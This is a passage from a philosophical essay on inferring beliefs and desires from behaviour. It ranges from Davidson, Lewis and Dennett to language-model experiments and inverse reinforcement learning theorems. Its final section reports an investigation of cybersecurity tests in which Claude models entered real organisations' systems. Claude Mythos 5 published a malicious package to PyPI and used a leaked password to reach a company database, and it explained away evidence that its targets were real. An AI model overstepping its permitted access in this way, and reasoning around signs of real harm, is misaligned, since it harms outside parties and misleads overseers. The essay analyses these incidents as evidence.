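Davidson compares two equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. He thinks the tie is harmless because both interpretations record the same facts. This conclusion is milder than Quine's, and it is plausible only where someone can convert one interpretation into the other. It does not obviously cover the robot, since wanting a lamp and wanting a charger seem to be different states of affairs. Davidson would not have applied the method to the robot anyway, because he held that only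 creatures with a language have beliefs.

### Lewis and Dennett

Lewis's method can start without language. Two of his six constraints on interpreting Karl concern belief, desire and action. By the principle that he calls Rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. By his version of Charity, Karl should believe what someone with his evidence and training ought to believe, and desire what he ought to desire, by standards roughly like ours. The other four concern Karl's language:

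- Truthfulness: Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully.
- Generativity: simple rules give the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The Triangle principle: his attitudes as we express them match his attitudes as he would express them.

The difference between the two kinds of charity matters whenever an agent has had misleading evidence. Davidson's interpreter tries to interpret Karl as being right, while Lewis's attributes to him the mistakes she would have made in his place. If Karl has only ever seen white swans, Lewis's interpreter should assume he expects the next one to be white, even if it is in fact black.

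Lewis's credo implies that he would take a perfect tie between two interpretations as a sign that some constraint was missing. In *New Work* he adds the constraint that reasonable attitudes are more likely to concern the more natural properties, those whose members really resemble each other. This counts against saying that the robot wants whatever is green until next Tuesday and red afterwards, even though that desire fits its behaviour so far perfectly.

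Dennett counts any system as a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and widely by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. He distinguishes this from the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which uses knowledge of what the parts are for. A person who plays against a chess computer rarely knows its program, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

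Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how beliefs can be real if their content is fixed by the best interpretation of behaviour. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description contains some errors. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour, so they were there before anyone noticed them. But two interpreters may describe the same behaviour differently, one accepting more errors for a simpler description. Dennett allows that their interpretations could even make different predictions without any deeper fact determining which is true. He therefore accepts indeterminacy even where two interpretations do not fit the behaviour equally well at every point.

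### Would Block's machine be a believer?

Block's conversing machine behaves like a thinking person for an hour, so an interpretationist who counts only behaviour seems committed to saying that it has beliefs. Whether they are depends partly on what makes an interpretation good. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three criteria. A good hypothesis should predict accurately, do so across a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances, and make its predictions easy to derive. Applying these criteria to ELIZA, they deny that it has beliefs, even if it could fool someone for an hour. Treating ELIZA as a thinker fails to predict the mistakes that we can predict by treating it as a lookup table.

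Their reasoning leads to the opposite result for Block's machine, at least in the version modelled on Aunt Bertha. That machine makes no revealing mistakes within the hour. Its table is far too large for anyone to use to predict its replies, but someone who knows Aunt Bertha could predict many of them in seconds, including replies to questions nobody will ask.

Block's original version instead chooses at random among all the sensible continuations. If the judge asks for its husband's name, it may answer "Herb" in one run and "Joe" in another. An interpreter can't predict which by assigning it beliefs, so before it answers it has no belief on the subject. Once it has typed "Herb", most sensible continuations are consistent with that answer, and an interpreter can start to predict what it will say about its husband.

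Some philosophers consider more than behaviour. Davidson also considers a system's past. In 1987 he imagined that lightning had created an exact physical duplicate of him in a swamp, and he denied that the duplicate would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about. He would presumably say the same of a conversing machine that came together by accident. Dennett's suggestion to Block about exponential search concerns a system's processing, and it implies that the Aunt Bertha machine is not intelligent. An interpretationist who adds no such condition should accept that the machine has beliefs and that having beliefs does not require much.

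### What ChatGPT wants

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models. They formulate it as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

On this formulation, whether ChatGPT wants anything depends on what the name "ChatGPT" refers to. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman look for an entity whose behaviour we can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and they try not to divide the system too finely. They agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole does not qualify. The same network can write as a physician in one conversation and as a conspiracy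 theorist in another. It follows that the model as a whole wants nothing, and any desires belong to something narrower, such as the assistant that a user meets in one conversation.

There are still rival accounts of what such an assistant wants. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people answer questions because they want something. An assistant that explains a train timetable might want to help the user, or it might want to write what a helpful assistant would write. These desires lead to different replies only when the most helpful reply differs from the one a typical helpful assistant would give, so ordinary conversations provide little evidence for either.

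### Models that coin new names

Lederman and Mahowald argue for attributing beliefs and intentions to language models. The view they oppose is that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. Photocopied words still have meaning, because they are copies of words that an author meant. Lederman and Mahowald think this account can explain most of what models write, including many new sentences, because a model takes from human text both its words and what makes a string of words intelligible.

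New names are harder to explain in this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald describe prompting GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name so that the user could guess who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. The picture did not exist until the model drew it, so no earlier text could have referred to those parts.

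The reference might instead come from human intentions elsewhere in the process. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback during training, the model's makers, the user who wrote the prompt and the reader. They object to the first three because models without such feedback could probably do the task, makers build models for different purposes, and a randomly generated prompt could produce the same text. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but it may imply that words the wind happens to draw in sand also have meaning. If the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the usual theory of how people introduce names would apply without change.

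This is some evidence for intentions, but only if the invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the reply that they do not. The example also shows how much an interpretation depends on how the model would answer questions nobody has asked. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died with Robespierre, so several of the clues fit him too. If the model would consistently give Robespierre's birthplace and profession when questioned further, the best interpretation is that it had him in mind. If its answers would vary between the two men from run to run, it resembles Block's random machine and had not settled on anyone.

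### Testing for a single belief

Measuring how well beliefs predict a model's behaviour in general takes more than a few striking conversations. Smolin and Wilder measured this for nine language models, giving each model 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a case was a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was a moment in a game of Werewolf, where players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. In the third, it was a pair of conditions from a social science experiment, and the model had to predict which would produce the higher average result.

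Smolin and Wilder used sixteen prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the unknown fact was, to be answered with a number, one of five ranges or a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They let the model decide by its own standards in one of these, and used the other twelve to present four decision problems in three ways each. For example, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3% in one prompt, made a missed case twice as bad as a needless screening in another, and in a third offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who simply maximises expected value should answer all three alike, because a payoff ratio of *r* to 1 implies a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1).

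The researchers then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. For a decision *j*, they linked the belief to the answer by the formula

logit Pr(*yes*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula makes a yes more likely as the belief gets stronger. The size of β*ⱼ* sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* together set the level of belief at which it does so. For the numerical report, they assumed that the model's stated probability varies randomly around *z*.

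After fitting these links on some cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. One score was how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where chance would give 0.5. For highly capable models, this score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still rose with the inferred belief, but weakly and noisily, whereas strong models' decisions switched almost cleanly at a threshold.

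The gap widened in a test where the researchers fitted the links on two domains and two of the three ways of describing a decision, then predicted the third description in the third domain. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Wording also affected weaker models more, and their threshold probability was often higher for accepting a bet than for taking an equivalent decision. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the answer to a single question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

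### Why the link has to be restricted

These scores would mean little if any connection between *z* and the answers were allowed. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible patterns. If we divided the line from 0 to 1 into 8,192 segments and assigned a pattern to each, a single number could encode any set of decisions. Predicting withheld answers gives some protection, because such a code could not predict random ones. But it might do well with a system whose answers were regular for reasons unlike belief. For example, a model might reliably recommend screening when it puts the risk between 10% and 20% or above 90%, and never otherwise. Its recommendations would be predictable, but they would make no sense as an attempt to find disease. The requirement that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely excludes such a model.

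Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible link and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. They also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the true answer that *z* had missed. They found very little for highly capable models, so the simple version was not leaving out an obvious second factor.

If we raised every belief by the same amount on the logit scale and raised every decision threshold to match, the thirteen decisions would be exactly as probable as before. This is a small example of Lewis's pair of compensating twists. We fix the scale by assuming that the model's stated probabilities are right about its beliefs on average, which resembles his principle of Truthfulness. A model that consistently understated its beliefs, and acted on thresholds that were higher by the same amount, would therefore appear candid.

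The test also covers belief better than desire. In most of the decisions, the prompt supplied the goal by specifying costs, payoffs or a threshold, leaving little room for rival hypotheses about what the model wanted. Formal results on inferring goals from behaviour prove that behaviour can fit rival hypotheses even when an agent is perfectly rational. Each prompt also included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could have written down an estimate and compared it with the threshold. An interpretationist has no objection to a belief that works this way. Someone who thinks that a belief needs an inner vehicle will also want to examine the model's internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* covers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

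### Whose beliefs are they?

Karl has one body and one life, so Lewis never had to ask which thing he was interpreting. A language model serves many users at once. Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates for the holder of its beliefs:

- The model, meaning the network's structure and weights wherever they run.
- A physical instance, meaning a particular piece of hardware running the model.
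- A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread, which continues through a conversation even if the company switches to another model halfway.
- A persona, meaning a stable character with recognisable beliefs, values and traits.

Hardware is a poor candidate for the subject of the beliefs and desires, because one processor may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may move between processors in different cities. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours threads, but speaks only of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", the states that interpretationism would ascribe, without the further claim that they are real beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads, because a new model that takes over a conversation has to process the transcript again from the beginning,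 and its internal states replace those of the old model. This is a good reason to prefer virtual instances for someone who identifies beliefs with internal states. A pure interpretationist should care only whether one set of beliefs and desires still predicts what comes next, and it may do so if the new model carries on in the same character.

Personas matter because a user can sometimes talk a model out of its usual character, after which the old beliefs and desires no longer predict its replies. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that combining a persona with an instance, or with the model, may identify a more coherent holder of beliefs and desires. Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the minds of such characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense, against the view that characters exist only in the user's imagination. Wilder leaves open the possibility that an agent beneath the personas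 has beliefs of its own, in which case contradictions between personas might show that this agent is incoherent.

Smolin and Wilder investigated part of this question using two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model reason about the unknown fact five separate times without stating a number. They then continued each of the five pieces of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. If beliefs belonged only to the trained network, the answers should not have depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. But differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case.

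In a second version, they asked all sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers from the same branch usually predicted one another better than answers from different branches did, sometimes much better, but answers from different branches still had some predictive value. It is therefore useful to attribute some beliefs to the model and others to an instance that has reasoned its way to them. As with Block's random machine, chance partly determines what a particular instance comes to believe.

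The success of the main test is compatible with Goldstein and Lederman's doubts about the model as a whole. The model received the sixteen prompts for a case separately, so the single number describes something that separate runs have in common. But the model's behaviour varies most when prompts try to change its character, and the experiment did not use such prompts or compare personas.

### Too many minds?

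Critics object that interpretationism ascribes minds too freely. We could predict that an apple will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. Lederman and Mahowald reply that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system must do better than other ways of predicting its behaviour. We have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall, and the theory of gravity predicts its motion more accurately and in far more situations. For people, ascribing desires works better than the physical alternative. Atomic physics could in principle predict whether a friend will buy coffee, but nobody could do the calculation, whereas the prediction is easy if we know that she wants coffee.

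This excludes apples, but it makes having a mind depend on how hard the alternative explanation is to use. Creatures clever enough to predict us from physics would not need to attribute beliefs to us, yet it would be absurd to conclude that we had none. Dennett answers that such creatures would miss a pattern in our behaviour. They could calculate every movement of a man who promises on the telephone to be home for dinner, but they would not see why so many different sequences of movements would all have ended with his arrival. But if the pattern is there whether or not anyone needs it, then a thermostat exhibits a very simple pattern of the same kind. An interpretationist can accept this and say that a thermostat has so few of the capacities we associate with belief that we learn almost nothing about it by calling it a believer.

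Lederman and Mahowald make a similar concession for language models. They think that, on many philosophical views, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that beliefs in the interpretationist's sense require neither consciousness nor intelligence. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but less interesting to anyone who hoped to learn whether a model understands or feels anything.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT is not a thinker because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Interpretationists also connect thought with rationality, but they require only that enough of a system's behaviour makes sense, since people misspeak and misremember without ceasing to be believers. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found in newer models only partly supports this reply,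 because consistent beliefs can still be badly inferred from the evidence.

### The robot's goal

An interpreter could say that the robot wants the lamp, or that it wants the charger and has a false belief about where the charger is. An interpreter who simply minimised false beliefs would choose the lamp. Lewis's charity favours the charger, at least on the first trip to the green lamp after the engineers have moved things. In training, the charger was always under the green lamp, so a reasonable learner would expect to find it there. Dennett's standard also favours the charger, because a battery-driven machine ought to want power.

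What the robot would do next matters more. Suppose it cannot recognise a charger by sight, and the engineers recharge it by hand whenever it fails. As on the dispositional account, if it soon searched elsewhere, that would favour the interpretation that its goal is the charger. If it returned to the green lamp every time, its supposed belief that the charger is there would become harder to justify, and the lamp would eventually be the better interpretation of its goal. No exact number of trips marks the change. A learner that had found the charger there 1,000 times, and estimated the chance of success by a simple count of past trips, would need about 1,000 failures before it considered failure as likely as success on the next trip. A learner that allowed for the engineers moving the furniture would give up much sooner. Between those points, Dennett could say that there is no fact about which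 goal the robot has, while Lewis would look for a further constraint.

The same verdict applies to the copy that works from a table, since it would make the same trips. It also applies to two robots that never stop returning to the lamp but differ inside. The first might find power by consulting a map on which the charger is permanently marked under the green lamp, whatever the robot experiences. The second might contain nothing about chargers and simply steer towards green light. An interpretationist who counts only behaviour has to say that both want the lamp, even though most people would see the first robot's map as a good reason to say that it wants the charger and is wrong about where it is.

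## How far behaviour determines goals: the formal results

A robot that follows a wrong map and a robot that steers towards green light could make the same trips forever. Researchers have studied this kind of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Many of their theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. If several explanations still fit the policy, watching the agent for longer in the same environment would not rule any of them out.

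### Policies, rewards and planners

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and here represents the agent's goal. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner finds the policy that earns the most reward in the long run, whereas a realistic model of a human planner must include forgetfulness, impatience and other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) calls a planner *p* and a reward function *R* compatible with a policy π when *p*(*R*) = π.

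Suppose that an agent has two actions and always goes left. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |

On the first description, the agent wants to go left and does so. On the second, it would rather go right but always picks the worse option. On the third, it acts from habit and wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same three pairs for every policy, however complicated, by giving one reward value to whatever the policy does and another to everything else. They also prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. So even someone who knew everything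 an agent would do could not infer anything about what it wants without an assumption about the planner.

This matters to anyone who wants to build a machine to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour and then maximise it. Whatever the machine did, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would imply that it had lost at least half as much reward as the worst possible actions would lose.

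### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

Preferring simpler pairs does little to rule out the three in the table, even the seemingly contrived one in which the agent always defeats itself. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy in one easy step, so the policy is never much more complex than the pair. A few lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

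We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* produce a policy, then −*R* and a planner that minimises wherever *p* maximises produce the same policy. The second pair is only about two minus signs more complex. A person who wants to be happy and has ordinary biases is therefore hardly simpler than one who wants to be miserable and plans in exactly the opposite way.

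Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the ones in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each price reflects desire and how much reflects this bias. People from different cultures, or the same person on different occasions, judge this split differently. If the policy does not contain this information, the reasonable pair must add it.

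They argue for this conjecture without proving it, and it is open to doubt. The shortest program for a person's policy might itself calculate what would satisfy her desires, in which case the pairs in the table would contain her real reward function under another name. Similarly, in physics, a "law" that just outputs the whole history of the universe is, by the same reasoning, about as simple as the true laws together with the initial conditions, and the shortest version of it might work by running those laws. We could then use simplicity to find the right mechanism, but not to decide which part of it to call the reward.

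People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about likely desires and reasonable behaviour, which do not come from observation. The principles of charity and rationality play the same role in interpretationism.

### Trading belief against desire

Suppose we make the strongest assumption about the planner, that it always maximises expected utility. The observer still has to separate belief from desire. Imagine that Ana and Ben can bet on tomorrow's weather, and that each bet pays *x* units if it rains and *y* if it is dry. Ana thinks that the probability of rain is 0.5 and values a unit equally in either weather. Ben thinks that the probability is 0.25 but values a unit three times as much in rain, perhaps because he will need a taxi. Their expected utilities for a bet are:

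- Ana: 0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × *y* = 0.5(*x* + *y*)
- Ben: 0.25 × 3*x* + 0.75 × *y* = 0.75(*x* + *y*)

Ben's figure is always one and a half times Ana's, so they rank all such bets alike. The same method works for any number of states. An interpreter can multiply the probability of each state by any positive factor, divide the utilities in that state by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

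Watching them learn would not distinguish them either. If a forecast favours rain by four to one, Ana's odds of rain rise from 1 to 4 and Ben's from 1/3 to 4/3. Because Ben values a unit three times as much in rain, their choices still match.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an observer can work out a single set of probabilities from choices that satisfy certain axioms. But the method assumes that a prize has the same value in every state. It would assign both of them a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for Ben. We could ask Ben directly, but his answer is another act, and to interpret it we have to assume something about what he wants it to achieve.

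### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Even when the observer knows both the planner and the agent's beliefs, the policy does not determine a unique reward function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number obviously changes nothing. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines by the formula

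*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s*′. Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 2 for a doorway on the robot's route and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward function, the robot gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when it enters the doorway and loses 2 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, the loss is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If it stays, it loses 0.2 at every later step, and these losses, once discounted, also add up to 1.8. The bonus for entering the doorway therefore has no effect on where the robot goes.

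In general, the added terms cancel along any route, leaving only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) after *n* steps. The first term approaches zero as the route gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that shaping therefore preserves how all policies rank, including which are optimal. Andrew Ng and colleagues had proved the result for optimal policies in 1999.

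If an agent sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, its behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another, whereas an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an agent sometimes takes worse actions in this way, in one fixed environment, the only ambiguities left are shaping and the rewards for things that never happen under the optimal policy.

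### Choosing the environment

An experimenter can remove more of the ambiguity by changing the agent's environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can change the environment at will and see the agent's whole policy each time. They ignore differences in the scale of the rewards or in a constant added to every reward, which they compare to counting in cents instead of dollars.

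Their procedure first finds the agent's favourite state. The experimenter pairs the states and arranges the world so that one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the agent's least favourite state.

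The experimenter then lets the agent choose, in each remaining state, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each experiment halves the possible range for the point of indifference, so ten experiments locate it to within a thousandth. For *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments in the whole procedure is proportional to log(*d*/ε).

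Real experimenters have less power over an agent's environment, but they can still change parts of it. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It might also like a square *y* that lies on the way. By rearranging the maze's walls, the experimenter discovers that the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four. Engineers could do something similar with the lamp and the charger.

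The method works only if the agent acts optimally in every world, and therefore understands each one as soon as the experimenter has built it. The robot with a permanently wrong map doesn't meet this condition. Amin and Singh also assume that reward depends only on the state, which rules out potential shaping except by a constant. If reward can depend on moves from one state to another, a shaped reward function gives the same optimal behaviour in every world with the same states and discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that varying the environment need not help if the agent is irrational, because an agent that perfectly minimises −*R* acts like one that perfectly maximises *R* in every environment.

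### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

One can also start from the goal and infer something like beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as input and acts to achieve it. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

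Suppose a door opens on some fixed proportion of pushes. We could tell the agent to push it 50 times and to choose in advance between two goals, having it open at most 20 times or having it open more than 20 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. If we vary the number 20 and note where its choice switches, we learn roughly how often the door opens, without looking inside the agent.

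Richens and colleagues use choices of this either-or kind to estimate the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another. For *n* > 1, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, an estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error rises to about 0.14. Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that pursues only immediate results and acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the behaviour of such an agent may reveal nothing about them.

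The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

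The method of Richens and colleagues recovers the real behaviour of the environment, which a competent agent's policy has to reflect. If we assume instead that the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. But the method depends only on the policy, so it gives the same answer for a copy of the agent that looks up every move in a table. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

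The method also does not identify a goal that nobody gave the agent. Richens and colleagues compare three tasks, each of which takes two of the environment, the goal and the policy as inputs and finds the third. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their method finds the environment. An observer of our robot knows only its policy and the actual room, which may differ from the room the robot believes it is in.

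### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An observer who cannot identify an agent's beliefs might still predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility according to a causal model of the world. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, and that the observer can measure its utility *Y*. They then ask when the observer can rule out a decision after someone changes the environment by fixing a variable *Z* at the value *z*.

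If *Y* is either 0 or 1 and the system has no further information about the case, their condition simplifies to a short inequality. The observer can rule out decision *d*\* if and only if there is another decision *d* for which

*P*(*Y* = 1, *Z* = *z* | *d*) + *P*(*Y* = 0, *Z* = *z* | *d*\*) − 1 > 0,

where the probabilities come from training. The reasoning compares the worst case for *d* with the best case for *d*\*. In cases where *Z* already had the value *z*, training shows how each decision turned out. In the others, the observer has to allow that the system expects *d* to fail every time and *d*\* to succeed.

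In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. Doctors then want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure is good only because they take another drug. For all the observer knows, the system expects A to work for only 40% of the new patients and B for as many as 80%, the original 20% plus all of the unknown 60%. The worst-case gap is therefore −0.4 for A over B, and it is −0.8 for B over A. Since neither is positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though A did better in training among patients with good blood pressure.

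The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure, and A worked for all of them and B for a third, the gap would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, enough to rule out B. If the situation was very rare in training, the gap approaches −1, its lowest possible value, and the observer learns nothing. The robot is in this position when the engineers first separate the lamp and the charger.

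Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy for *Y*. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to *Y*, the gap again falls to −1. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where *Y* does, the gaps in the medical example are no worse than −0.64 and −0.82. Observing training in several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But if the observer knows only that something about *Z* will change, and not how, no amount of data from a single training environment rules out any decision.

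### Motives and moral outlooks in practice

These theorems concern what is possible in principle. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, trained classifiers to infer the characters of simulated agents from their actions and measured the classifiers' accuracy. They prompted one language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play 36 characters in a grid world, each combining one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems".

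The classifiers identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best classifier identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The classifiers recovered 97% of the available information about motivation and 16.3% of the available information about belief systems.

The result suggests only that a simple aim such as collecting wealth leaves a clear statistical trace, whereas helping someone may express kindness, an expectation of repayment or a plan to build an alliance. It does not show that desires are easier to infer than beliefs. Starace and Soule took their nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a character is good, neutral or evil and also lawful, neutral or chaotic. These are moral outlooks, which resemble desires at least as much as beliefs about what is the case.

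The classifiers also had an advantage over the observers in the theorems, because they learned from examples labelled with the right answer. Those labels recorded the character Starace and Soule had told the model to play, but the model did not always follow the instruction. One character labelled chaotic evil reported a prison warden's abuses to the authorities, which may reflect the model's safety training. The classifiers did worse on characters played by other language models.

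### False belief or disregard for harm?

One case shows how hard it can be to separate what a system believes from what it cares about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

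The model might have believed that everything it touched was simulated, or it might not have cared enough about the harm. These explanations trade off as Ana's and Ben's do. Suppose finding the text is worth 1 to a model. The model might put the chance that a company is real at 1% and count harm to a real company as a loss of 50, or it might put the chance at 50% and count the harm as a loss of 1. In both cases the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the model goes ahead.

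At first, Anthropic favoured the false-belief explanation because the model's written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September 2026 it published a longer assessment of these incidents and a fourth, and concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Its investigators tested the false-belief explanation in several ways.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the incident on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. So it could recognise the evidence but tended to explain it away in context.

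They also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers were yes around the time it committed to uploading the package. Almost none were by the time it published the package, though the share rose again to about 30% towards the end of the record. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note, compared with 13% when they did not. When it had admitted possible harm, they asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

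The most informative test changed the evidence and let the model continue from there. Adding signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took the harmful step in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

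Other models responded differently to the same kind of test. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced how often the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model stopped in every run when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in no run when they began it with a statement that the target was simulated.

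Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved both reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue and recklessness about harm. It also examined the models' activations, but regarded those results as inconclusive on their own. The edited records are better evidence than the original acts because the edits change what the model has reason to believe, but not its training or, presumably, its concern about harm. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed, which is a reason to suspect that its concern about harm was weak.

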